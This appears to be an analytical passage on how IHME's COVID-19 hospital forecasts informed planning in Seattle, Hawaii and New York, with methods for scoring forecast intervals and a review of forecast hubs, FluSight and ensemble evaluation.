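Hospitals and governments consulted IHME's forecasts when preparing for COVID-19 patients. It is harder to establish whether the forecasts changed what they did, because planners usually also watched other models and their own wards, and some had acted before IHME published anything.

### Seattle and Hawaii

IHME first built the model for UW Medicine, the University of Washington's hospital system. According to *Forecasting the impact of the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic*, planners there saw immediately from the projections that they had to add capacity fast. They suspended non-urgent operations, rearranged ordinary and intensive care beds, and discussed when they might have to adopt crisis standards of care, which aim to do the most good for the greatest number of patients when resources run short. In March, IHME reported that the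 system planned to increase its beds temporarily by 65%.

This is good evidence that UW Medicine used the forecasts but weak evidence that it needed them. The account comes from IHME, which belongs to the same university, and hospitals without the model took much the same steps. Northwell Health in New York cancelled elective surgery on 16 March, ten days before IHME's first public release, and discharged several thousand patients over the next week and a half, according to ProPublica. IHME's account also doesn't mention the uncertainty intervals. Managers deciding whether to cancel operations only had to know that demand would probably exceed their beds.

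Hawaii's officials consulted IHME's forecast and decided not to act on it. *Mitigation Planning and Policies Informed by COVID-19 Modeling* (Lee, Do and colleagues, 2022) describes how policymakers with few or no epidemiologists to ask turned to IHME's website because it gave a date by which a state might run out of beds. Hawaii's officials were considering whether to convert hotel rooms or a convention center into wards, an expensive project that would have involved the US Army Corps of Engineers. IHME forecast a surge that would overwhelm the state's hospitals, but Hawaii then had fewer than five deaths, so the forecast used the pooled admissions-per-death ratio.

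A local team ran a simple transmission model with parameters specific to Hawaii, which reflected the state's early restrictions on air and sea travel. The team projected no surge in the same period. On its advice, the state held off on converting the Hawaii Convention Center and agreed to reconsider later. A surge of the size IHME had forecast never came, and Lee and colleagues credit the local work with saving millions of dollars.

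IHME's forecast therefore helped to raise the question, and the local model seems to have settled it. But Lee and colleagues worked on the modelling or for the state agencies, and they acknowledge that they have no comparison showing what Hawaii would have done otherwise. The state might have refused to pay the price anyway.

### New York's bed plans

New York began preparing for a surge before IHME published its first forecasts on 26 March. On 22 March, Governor Cuomo said the state had 53,000 beds and might need 110,000, and he required every hospital to plan for at least 50% more beds.

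By 2 April, New York was consulting IHME's forecasts along with other models. "We follow all the models," Cuomo said that day, according to Rev's *Governor Andrew Cuomo New York Update Briefing Transcript April 2* (2020). He expected the state to need 70,000 to 110,000 beds at a peak 7 to 30 days away, and complained that such broad ranges made planning difficult.

Rev's *Andrew Cuomo New York COVID-19 Briefing Transcript April 10* (2020) shows where the numbers came from. Columbia University had projected a need for 136,000 beds in New York City alone. The consulting firm McKinsey had projected 110,000, with a moderate scenario of 55,000, and IHME 73,000. IHME's forecast was probably the source of the lower end of Cuomo's range. By then the state had raised its capacity to 90,000 beds and added overflow sites. This was more than IHME's forecast called for, so the state would probably have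 expanded about as much without it.

Cuomo's range was too broad to plan with, but still far too narrow to include the actual peak of fewer than 19,000 hospital patients. It covered only the differences between several models' point forecasts. The uncertainty about the outcome was larger, because the models could all be wrong in the same direction, and all of them forecast too many patients.

### The nursing home directive

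On 25 March, New York's health department ordered nursing homes to accept medically stable patients with confirmed or suspected COVID-19 and barred the homes from requiring a test first. Chin and colleagues describe this as a major mistake. They write that hospitals discharged more than 4,500 COVID-19 patients to nursing homes because officials wrongly expected hospitals to be overrun, and that the more than 5,800 deaths in nursing homes might have been largely avoidable.

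There is fairly good evidence that officials were worried about hospital beds. RiverheadLOCAL's *As coronavirus began to escalate, state officials ordered nursing homes to accept* (2020) reports that the department cited "an urgent need to expand hospital capacity". Cuomo gave a similar explanation that May. But the worry need not have come from a model. Empire Center's *Like Fire Through Dry Grass*, a critical account of the policy, suggests that officials were probably thinking of the overwhelmed hospitals in China and Italy. The worry can't have come from IHME's public forecasts, which appeared a day after the order.

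Cuomo says the state was following federal guidance. Rep. Lawler's office's *Letter to NY Officials on Cuomo Nursing Home Directive* quotes his 2024 statements to Congress, in which he said that a federal policy of 13 March already directed nursing homes to accept COVID-19 patients from hospitals. According to Rep. Lawler's office's *NY GOP Letter to CDC and CMS*, the Republican majority on a House subcommittee found the order inconsistent with federal guidance. The House Oversight Committee's *New COVID Select Memo Exposes Former New York Governor Andrew Cuomo* reports that Birx, the former White House coordinator, testified that the order violated that guidance. If Cuomo is right, bed forecasts of any kind influenced the order less than Chin and colleagues suggest.

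The number of deaths it caused is also in dispute. An analysis cited in testimony to the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic (2023) associated the policy with several hundred, and possibly more than 1,000, additional deaths. The Greater New York Hospital Association (GNYHA) testified that the virus reached nursing homes mainly through community spread. Hospitals had an interest in that conclusion, but both claims could be true, because the order could have added hundreds of deaths even if most outbreaks started in other ways. Even 1,000 is a small part of the 5,800 deaths, so most of them would probably have occurred without the order.

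### Whether the intervals were too wide to use

IHME's April intervals had much better coverage than the March ones, but Marchant and colleagues thought they might be too wide to guide policy. IHME called its intervals "appropriately large" in the April preprint and wrote that planners "will want to plan for the higher values in the range". In *Caution Warranted*, Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell (2020) described the intervals as already broad but said that they would have to be wider still to reflect every source of uncertainty, even though this would make the forecasts less useful for guiding policy.

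A calibrated interval can still be unhelpful. Suppose a hospital has room for 1,000 COVID-19 patients and the interval runs from 500 to 2,000. The hospital's managers can't tell whether they need another ward. If the forecaster published an interval of 800 to 1,300 instead, it would look more useful, but 2,000 patients would be just as likely and the managers would be less prepared for them. If the hospital had room for 2,500 patients, the wide interval would be enough to show that no new ward was needed.

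Forecasters can honestly narrow an interval only by learning more. Jewell and colleagues made a similar point when they recommended using patient-level and local data to forecast hospital demand. Marchant and colleagues were probably right that very wide intervals were little help to policymakers, but that is a reason to improve the model rather than just narrow its intervals.

IHME's advice to plan for the higher values was sensible but vague. In the preprint, the upper limit for the national bed shortage was nearly seven times the point forecast, so planners could have justified almost any number of extra beds between the two. Jewell and colleagues also warned that people were reading the upper limits as a worst case. The model implied that less than 5% of the population would be infected, and if the share were higher, deaths would exceed the upper limits. They suggested publishing only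 the shaded band, because the central curve made the forecasts look more precise than they were.

### How many beds to prepare

There is a standard rule for choosing a number within the range, which operations researchers call the newsvendor rule. Let *C*u be the cost of each missing bed and *C*o the cost of each idle one. Adding one more bed saves *C*u if patients would otherwise exceed beds, and wastes *C*o if they would not. It is worth adding beds until these effects balance, which happens when the probability that the prepared beds are enough reaches

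*C*u / (*C*u + *C*o).

If being one bed short is nine times as bad as having one bed idle, a hospital should prepare for the 90th percentile of the forecast, the number of patients that demand has a 10% chance of exceeding. New York Governor Andrew Cuomo said on 2 April that ventilators were very expensive and the state was broke, but that a patient who needed one and didn't get it would die. For ventilators, being one short may be far more than nine times as bad as having one spare.

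Suppose the number of patients follows a lognormal distribution with a median of 1,000 and a correct 95% interval from 500 to 2,000. The table shows what happens if a hospital applies the 9 to 1 rule to this interval and to two faulty ones with the same median. Costs are given as multiples of the cost of one idle bed.

| Published 95% interval | Beds prepared | True chance of a shortage | Average idle beds | Average missing beds | Average cost |
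|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 to 2,000 (correct) | 1,573 | 10% | 540 | 31 | 820 |
| 769 to 1,300 (upper limit too low) | 1,187 | 31% | 227 | 104 | 1,160 |
| 200 to 5,000 (upper limit far too high) | 2,864 | 0.1% | 1,800 | 0.5 | 1,800 |

With the narrow interval, the hospital runs short three times as often as it intended, and its average cost rises by about 40%. With the very wide one, it almost never runs short, but it pays for about 1,800 idle beds on average and its cost more than doubles. An overly wide interval therefore also does harm, though less when a missing bed costs much more than an idle one.

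A hospital that follows the rule correctly at 9 to 1 will have spare beds nine times out of ten, so empty beds afterwards don't prove that the planning was bad. ProPublica cites an NPR analysis which found that the government had spent at least $660 million on field hospitals, most of which had treated no patients nearly four months into the pandemic. Some of that money paid for protection against a shortage, but some was probably spent because forecasts were much too high.

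Planning for the upper end of a 95% interval, the 97.5th percentile, makes sense only if a missing bed is 39 times as bad as an idle one. By the same reasoning, the lower end suits a planner who considers an idle bed 39 times as bad as a missing one. For 1 April, even the lower ends of IHME's intensive care intervals for New York were above the actual number of patients. Planners using any reasonable ratio would have prepared too many beds, so choosing a percentile this way can't make up for a badly misplaced forecast.

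The consequences of preparing too little or too much also differ between resources. Cuomo said he was least worried about beds, since the state could always find buildings to put them in, and more worried about staff and supplies. Northwell brought in 500 agency nurses, and one of its executives told ProPublica that they came a week too late. A hospital might therefore use a higher percentile of the forecast to plan for nurses than for beds, but IHME published only a central value and two limits, so planners had to estimate any other percentile themselves.

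### Counting only the errors that matter

Whether an error matters also depends on how quickly a hospital can correct it. Marshall, Parker and Gardner (2024), in *When are predictions useful?*, built this into a measure called the weighted contextual interval score, which adapts the scoring methods that Bracher and colleagues had explained. The user first chooses a threshold *δ*, the error at which a forecast stops being useful. A point forecast *x* of an outcome *y* then scores

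min(|*x* − *y*| / *δ*, 1).

Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for a useless one. The penalty stops growing once the error reaches *δ*, on the reasoning that the hospital has already done everything it could in response to the wrong number. Each interval's score is its usual interval score multiplied by *α*/(2*δ*), also capped at 1, where *α* is 0.05 for a 95% interval. The final score is the average over the point forecast and all the intervals.

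As a rough example, New York expanded its capacity from 53,000 beds to 90,000 between 22 March and 10 April, or by about 2,000 a day. If the state could correct a planning error at that rate, *δ* is 18,000 beds for a forecast nine days ahead and 4,000 for one two days ahead. IHME's 1 April point forecast for 10 April was more than 50,000 patients too high, so it scores 1. The 8 April forecast for the same day was about 2,400 too high and scores 0.6, which means it was of some use.

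Marshall and colleagues tested the score on 42 Maryland hospitals, with 30 to 919 beds, from July 2021 to July 2022. They trained a neural network to forecast each hospital's number of COVID-19 patients up to 21 days ahead, using data from the previous 90 days. They set *δ* to the average size of a hospital's daily changes in capacity, multiplied by the horizon. The 14-day forecasts had wider intervals than the two-day ones but generally scored better, because hospitals had more time to correct a mistake. During the Omicron wave, significantly more forecasts reached the threshold of uselessness. A Forecast Hub ensemble's four-week forecasts of statewide admissions also became much less useful when admissions were rising or falling steeply.

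The Maryland results probably make the forecasts look more accurate than they were, since the network may have used data that hospitals corrected later. The results also depend on the choice of *δ*. Scores are better at 14 days because the threshold is looser, not because the forecasts are more accurate. The score also counts a missing bed and an idle bed as equally bad, so it leaves out the difference in cost that matters most in the newsvendor rule.

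Marshall and colleagues warn against using the score to rank forecasters, who could improve their results by publishing intervals they don't believe. Suppose a state has a 60% chance of 100 patients and a 40% chance of 5,000, and *δ* is 100. An honest 95% interval runs from 100 to 5,000 and is so wide that it always scores 1. A forecaster who ignores the possible surge and publishes an interval of exactly 100 scores 0 with 60% probability and 1 otherwise, an average of 0.4, and lower is better. Under the ordinary interval score, the honest interval does far better, scoring 4,900 while the narrow one averages 78,400.

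## How public epidemic forecasts are evaluated now

In March 2020 IHME decided for itself what to forecast, how to express uncertainty and when to publish, and outsiders had to work out afterwards how to test its forecasts. Many American forecasts of COVID-19 and flu now go through a forecast hub, a shared archive whose organizers set the format and scoring rules before anyone knows the outcome.

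### What a forecast hub requires

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub opened in April 2020 and supplied the death forecasts tested in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*. The Hub reports that every Tuesday morning its staff gathered the forecasts groups had submitted in the past week and combined them into an ensemble. CDC staff checked the results and posted them on Thursday.

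For hospitals, the Hub's rules differed from IHME's early practice as follows:

| | COVID-19 Forecast Hub | IHME in March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | weekly submissions | dated releases, on no fixed schedule |
| Target | confirmed patients admitted each day, as counted by HHS | beds needed, with no official count to check them against |
| Uncertainty | 23 quantiles | a central value and two limits |
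| Standard of comparison | a naive baseline | none |
| Scoring | regular, by the Hub | occasional comparisons by IHME, otherwise left to outsiders |

A quantile is the value that the outcome has a given chance of falling below. The Hub's 23 quantiles run from 1% to 99% and give a median and 11 intervals around it. A hospital that plans for the 90th percentile can read it directly from the forecast file instead of estimating it.

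The naive baseline works like the one for deaths, except that it carries forward the previous day's admissions. A model that can't beat this baseline is no more useful for forecasting than the latest count.

The Hub's organizers also keep old versions of the data, so researchers can train a new model on only the data available on a past date. Shandross, Ray and colleagues did this for hospital admissions in *Forecasting COVID-19 with Temporal Hierarchies and Ensemble Methods* (2025). This method avoids the main fault of the Tufts comparison with IHME, in which the new model received the true admissions for the whole test month.

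The COVID-19 Forecast Hub reports that it did not produce an ensemble hospital forecast until the week of 7 December 2020. It added a baseline for hospital forecasts only in September 2021, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

### The weighted interval score

Hubs mostly use the weighted interval score (WIS), which extends the interval score to a whole set of intervals. For a median *m*, an outcome *y* and *K* intervals, it is

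WIS = [½·|*y* − *m*| + Σ (*α*ₖ/2)·ISₖ] / (*K* + ½).

ISₖ is the interval score of the *k*-th interval, and *α*ₖ is the share of outcomes that should fall outside that interval, such as 0.05 for a 95% interval. Lower scores are better.

In an example with only two intervals, a cautious forecaster expects 100 admissions, with a 50% interval from 80 to 125 and a 95% interval from 50 to 200. The actual number is 150.

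- The median is off by 50, which contributes 25.
- The 50% interval is 45 wide and misses by 25. At this level each unit of a miss costs 2/0.5 = 4 points, so the interval score is 45 + 100 = 145, and a quarter of that is 36.25.
- The 95% interval is 150 wide and contains the outcome. It contributes 150 × 0.025 = 3.75.

The sum is 65, and dividing by 2.5 gives a WIS of 26. A second forecaster also expects 100 admissions but publishes much narrower intervals, from 95 to 105 and from 85 to 115:

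| Outcome | WIS of the cautious forecast | WIS of the narrow forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 150 admissions | 26.0 | 43.3 |
| 102 admissions | 6.4 | 1.7 |

The narrow forecast gains 4.7 points when admissions stay near 100 and loses 17.3 points when they jump to 150. If these were the only two possible outcomes, the narrow forecast would be better only when admissions were at least 3.7 times as likely to stay near 100 as to jump to 150.

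The WIS is in the same units as the outcome, which here is admissions. If a forecaster gave every quantile the same value, the WIS would equal the absolute error, which is 50 in the first row. Sensible intervals bring it below that. Because the score is in admissions, places with many patients dominate any average, so Shandross and colleagues scored the country as a whole separately from the states. Evaluators often divide a model's WIS by the baseline's, so that a value below 1 means the model did better than the baseline.

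### Hospital admissions, November 2021 to October 2022

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub's ensemble originally forecast hospital admissions 28 days ahead, but from late September 2021 the official version stopped at 14 days because of "persistent large inaccuracies" beyond that point (COVID-19 Forecast Hub, 2023). Even within 14 days, the uncertainty could be large. The Hub's weekly report on Texas from 13 June 2023 has a central forecast of roughly 100 admissions a day, with a range from 30 to 224 for 26 June.

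Shandross and colleagues kept the longer horizon and scored forecasts of daily admissions up to 28 days ahead, over a period that included the large Omicron wave and a smaller one in the summer of 2022. These are their average results for the states, Washington, D.C. and Puerto Rico:

| Model | Coverage of 95% intervals | Coverage of 50% intervals | WIS relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble (four-week version) | 94% | 64% | 0.72 |
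| Best new model by Shandross and colleagues | 90% | 51% | 0.83 |
| Columbia University | 75% | 32% | 0.84 |
| Baseline | 96% | 79% | 1.00 |
| Georgia Institute of Technology | 59% | 28% | 1.06 |
| Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory | 89% | 48% | 1.07 |
| University of Southern California | 50% | 21% | 1.70 |

The ensemble was close to calibrated at the 95% level, but three of the four groups that submitted forecasts throughout did worse than the baseline. Georgia Tech's 95% intervals covered 59% of outcomes, the same share as IHME's intervals for deaths. Columbia, like IHME, had intervals that were much too narrow but point forecasts good enough to give it a better score than most.

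Excess width is easier to see in the coverage of 50% intervals than in that of 95% intervals, where it barely shows. The baseline's 95% intervals contained 96% of outcomes, close to the target, but its 50% intervals contained 79%, so the 50% intervals were far too wide. IHME's hospital files give only the 95% limits, so even a full coverage study of them would be a weak test of whether the intervals were too wide.

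The new model combines simple statistical forecasts of daily, weekly and longer totals, using only past admissions. It scored about as well as Columbia's much more elaborate model, which supports the case for starting a hospital forecast from hospital counts. Shandross and colleagues chose their models using data up to October 2021 and tested them on later data, which makes the result more credible than most comparisons by a model's own developers. Two of them, Ray and Reich, had also worked on the Hub's ensemble, but they could not adjust the Hub's forecasts, which were already on file.

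The averages still somewhat overstate how well the forecasts performed. During the Omicron wave, most models had coverage below 95%, and the calmer summer raised the average. The comparison also leaves out groups that missed more than a tenth of the dates. One of them, the Karlen group, did not submit forecasts for most of the Omicron wave, when forecasting was hardest.

The best model also depended on the horizon. One of the new models had among the worst scores one week ahead and the second-best four weeks ahead. For the whole country, Columbia matched or beat the ensemble at three and four weeks ahead. IHME had also done better at the longer horizons in Canada.

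The ensemble's 94% can't be fairly compared with IHME's results from March 2020. The Hub's forecasts extended at most four weeks ahead, whereas IHME's first release covered four months. By late 2021 forecasters also had a daily federal count of admissions and more than a year of past waves to learn from. In addition, the Hub scored forecasts of admissions, while IHME's best-known forecasts were of occupied beds. Still, if many groups' combined forecasts were too inaccurate beyond 14 days for the Hub's organizers to publish, a forecast of hospital beds several months ahead needed extremely wide intervals.

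### Flu admissions in 2025–26

The CDC has run a flu forecasting contest called FluSight nearly every season since 2013–14. The CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) covers weekly hospital admission forecasts made between November 2025 and May 2026. Thirty-four teams contributed 53 models, 39 of which had enough forecasts to be ranked.

The FluSight ensemble, which the CDC uses in its public messages, came seventh and was one of 12 models that consistently beat the baseline in all jurisdictions. Google's AI model for science came first (Shamsi, 2026, *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations*).

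National admissions peaked at more than 40,000 in the week ending 27 December 2025. The ensemble's 50% and 95% intervals missed both the rise in late December and the fall in mid-January. Hospitals most needed the forecasts in those weeks, so a good average score over the season does not make up for these misses.

It is hard to tell whether flu forecasts are improving. According to *Title evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021-22 and 2022-23 seasons* (2024), 6 of 23 models beat the baseline in 2021–22 and 12 of 18 did in 2022–23. In 2025–26, 12 of 39 did, but that count includes only models that beat the baseline in every jurisdiction, so the lower share doesn't necessarily mean that the models have become worse. The forecasting target has also changed, from doctor visits for flu-like illness in the seasons up to 2019–20 to hospital admissions in later seasons, so Hines,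 Mathis and colleagues (2026) had to use a different score for each period in *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*.

The CDC also still publishes COVID-19 forecasts. In October 2026, CDC's *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* (2026) predicted about 3,600 new hospital admissions for the week ending 24 October, two weeks after the latest reported week, with a 95% interval from 2,500 to 5,800. The interval's upper limit was about 1.6 times the forecast, when admissions were low and changing slowly. IHME's upper limits for beds in Massachusetts in January 2021, near the peak of a major wave, were only 1.31 times its forecasts.

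### Overconfidence in case forecasts

Forecasts of new cases failed more badly than forecasts of hospital admissions. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated about 9.7 million case forecasts that 24 teams sent to the Hub for one to four weeks ahead. While cases were rising in the winter of 2020, the Delta wave and the early Omicron wave, the 95% intervals contained the reported number of cases less than 50% of the time.

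The problem extended beyond those weeks. Only one model reached 90% coverage at the national, state and county levels, and its submissions ended in June 2021, before the Delta wave. Some models' coverage was as low as 23%. No model's 50% intervals contained more than 36% of outcomes at any geographic level. Only seven models did better than the baseline at the state level.

The baseline always forecasts no change, yet it beat most teams when cases were rising or falling because its intervals were wider. The teams generally forecast too few cases during rises and too many during falls. In the last set of case forecasts that the CDC posted, in December 2021, reported cases fell outside the 95% interval in most places at every horizon.

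Intervals that were too narrow were therefore common, not peculiar to IHME, but some of the reasons differ. Case forecasters lacked an earlier signal like the case counts that death forecasters could use, and reported cases also depend on how many people get tested. IHME's March bed intervals were wrong partly because IHME treated a poorly known ratio of admissions to deaths as exact, which was an easier problem to fix.

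### Peaks are still hard to predict

Schienle (2026) reports on a German hub that forecast respiratory disease in the 2024–25 season, including hospital admissions for severe acute respiratory infections. The forecasts were well calibrated overall, and most models beat simple benchmarks. But many models predicted curves that were too flat and turned too early. For severe infections, these models put the turning point in late January instead of mid-February.

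Forecasts can be well calibrated overall and still miss the peak, because coverage gives every week the same weight. If a hub forecasts 30 weeks and the intervals miss only the three around the peak, coverage is a respectable 90%, but a hospital that relied on those intervals would have been short of staff during the peak. Scoring the height and date of the peak separately, as Dautel and colleagues did for IHME, avoids this problem but leaves only one test case per place and wave.

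The errors go in both directions. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* reports that forecasts of the Omicron wave in early 2022 consistently put the peak of cases about two weeks too late. Some of the models had not allowed for the vaccines' weaker protection against Omicron, and school holidays reduced contacts. Planners therefore can't correct the errors by moving every predicted peak in the same direction.

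### How many models to combine

An ensemble needs only a few models to forecast well. In *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026) tested different combinations of models that forecast cases and deaths in five European countries from March 2021 to March 2022. Most of the improvement from adding models came as ensembles grew from two to four. Nearly all ensembles of four or more models beat the naive baseline, and their performance depended less on which models they included.

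Becker and colleagues then tried selecting, at each date, the models with the best scores over the previous four weeks, in some versions giving more weight to the better ones. This had no consistent advantage over a plain median of all the models. They recommend using the unweighted median of about four to six models. The FluSight ranking is consistent with this advice, because a hospital choosing a forecast in November 2025 didn't know which six models would finish above the ensemble. The advice may need to change if the same model keeps ranking first each season.

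The study does not cover hospital patients or the first wave. An ensemble might not have helped in the first wave, because it reduces errors that differ between models but not errors they share. On 10 April 2020, Governor Cuomo listed three main projections for New York. Their median was 110,000 beds, nearly six times the actual peak, while IHME's forecast alone was about four times the peak.

### When an assumption fails

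The course of an epidemic more than a few weeks ahead depends heavily on what governments and the public do. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which started in December 2020, therefore defines several scenarios, for example with different levels of vaccine uptake, and each modeling group projects the coming months under all of them.

To separate errors in a scenario's assumptions from errors in the model, an evaluator first compares the assumptions with what happened, using measurable quantities such as the share of people vaccinated, and picks the closest scenario. The evaluator then scores that scenario's projections only for the weeks in which it stayed close to reality. Using this method, the hub's members found that scenarios stayed close for 22 weeks on average, until unexpected variants made them obsolete. During those weeks, the ensemble's intervals contained close to the intended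 share of outcomes.

If modellers can rerun the model, they can also measure the two errors. Suppose a model forecast 1,000 occupied beds assuming restrictions would stay, but the state lifted them and 3,000 beds were occupied. The modellers rerun the unchanged model with the actual reopening date and get 2,200. The broken assumption accounts for a factor of 2.2 and the model for the remaining factor of about 1.4. IHME's original curve did not represent transmission, so it could not be rerun this way.

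But timing can sometimes show whether a forecast failed because a state relaxed its rules. People entered hospital about 11 days after infection, so a forecast of bed use up to about 11 days after the change mostly tests the model. New York did not begin to reopen until 15 May 2020, so reopening can't explain the failure of IHME's forecast that the state's intensive care units would be empty of COVID-19 patients by mid-May. For states that reopened in late April, IHME could fairly attribute part of its June errors to its assumption that distancing would continue.

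A conditional interval also covers only one scenario, while most hospitals want the range for what will actually happen. For example, a state might expect about 500 patients if distancing continues, with a 95% interval from roughly 300 to 800, and about 2,000 if it ends, with an interval from 1,200 to 3,300. If both scenarios are equally likely, the overall interval runs from about 330 to 3,000. An interval of 300 to 800 is correct if distancing continues, but the outcome will fall outside it about half the time. IHME's March intervals were conditional on one scenario, and many readers did not know it.

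Publishing several scenarios is more honest, but modellers can excuse any miss if the scenarios are vague or none of them comes close to what happened. So the assumptions have to be specific enough for someone else to check.

### Testing forecasts before officials see them

Chin and colleagues concluded from IHME's record in New York that models should pass real-time performance tests, with criteria set in advance, before policymakers and health officials receive their results. One objection is that an emergency leaves no time for such tests. The number of hospital patients in New York was growing by about 12% a day at the start of April 2020, fast enough to more than double during a week's delay.

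Some tests would have been quick. For example, a rule could have barred forecasters from publishing 95% intervals for deaths unless the next day's counts fell inside them in at least 80% of states. IHME's first intervals would have failed on 30 March, when they contained the count in only 27% of states. For beds, a comparison with New York's patient count on 1 April would have shown that the forecast was more than four times too high.

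IHME's late April intervals, which contained the next day's deaths in 94% of states, would have met the same rule. Those releases forecast that New York would have no intensive care patients by mid-May. A next-day test can't detect this kind of error. But a test of four-week forecasts that began on 26 March would not have ended until 23 April, after the national peak.

*A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* shows that a planned test is possible during a surge. The researchers registered their protocol on 8 October 2020, at the start of the second wave, and tested forecasts from 13 teams from 12 October to 19 December. The intervals again tended to be too narrow. Several models beat a simple baseline for deaths up to four weeks ahead, but for cases only at shorter horizons. This is encouraging, though by October modellers had months of data and experience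 that they lacked in March.

IHME changed its model so often that one version's test results were little guide to the next version's accuracy. Testing every new version before release would have revealed the drop in coverage after the May revision, but it would also have delayed the 5 April correction and left officials with the much worse bed forecasts from the week before.

In an emergency like March 2020, it therefore seems better to publish a forecast at once, state clearly that it is untested, and show its score beside it as soon as there are counts to compare. Officials should be stricter about relying on a forecast when a decision is expensive and can wait. Hawaii, for example, had time to check IHME's forecast before converting its convention center.
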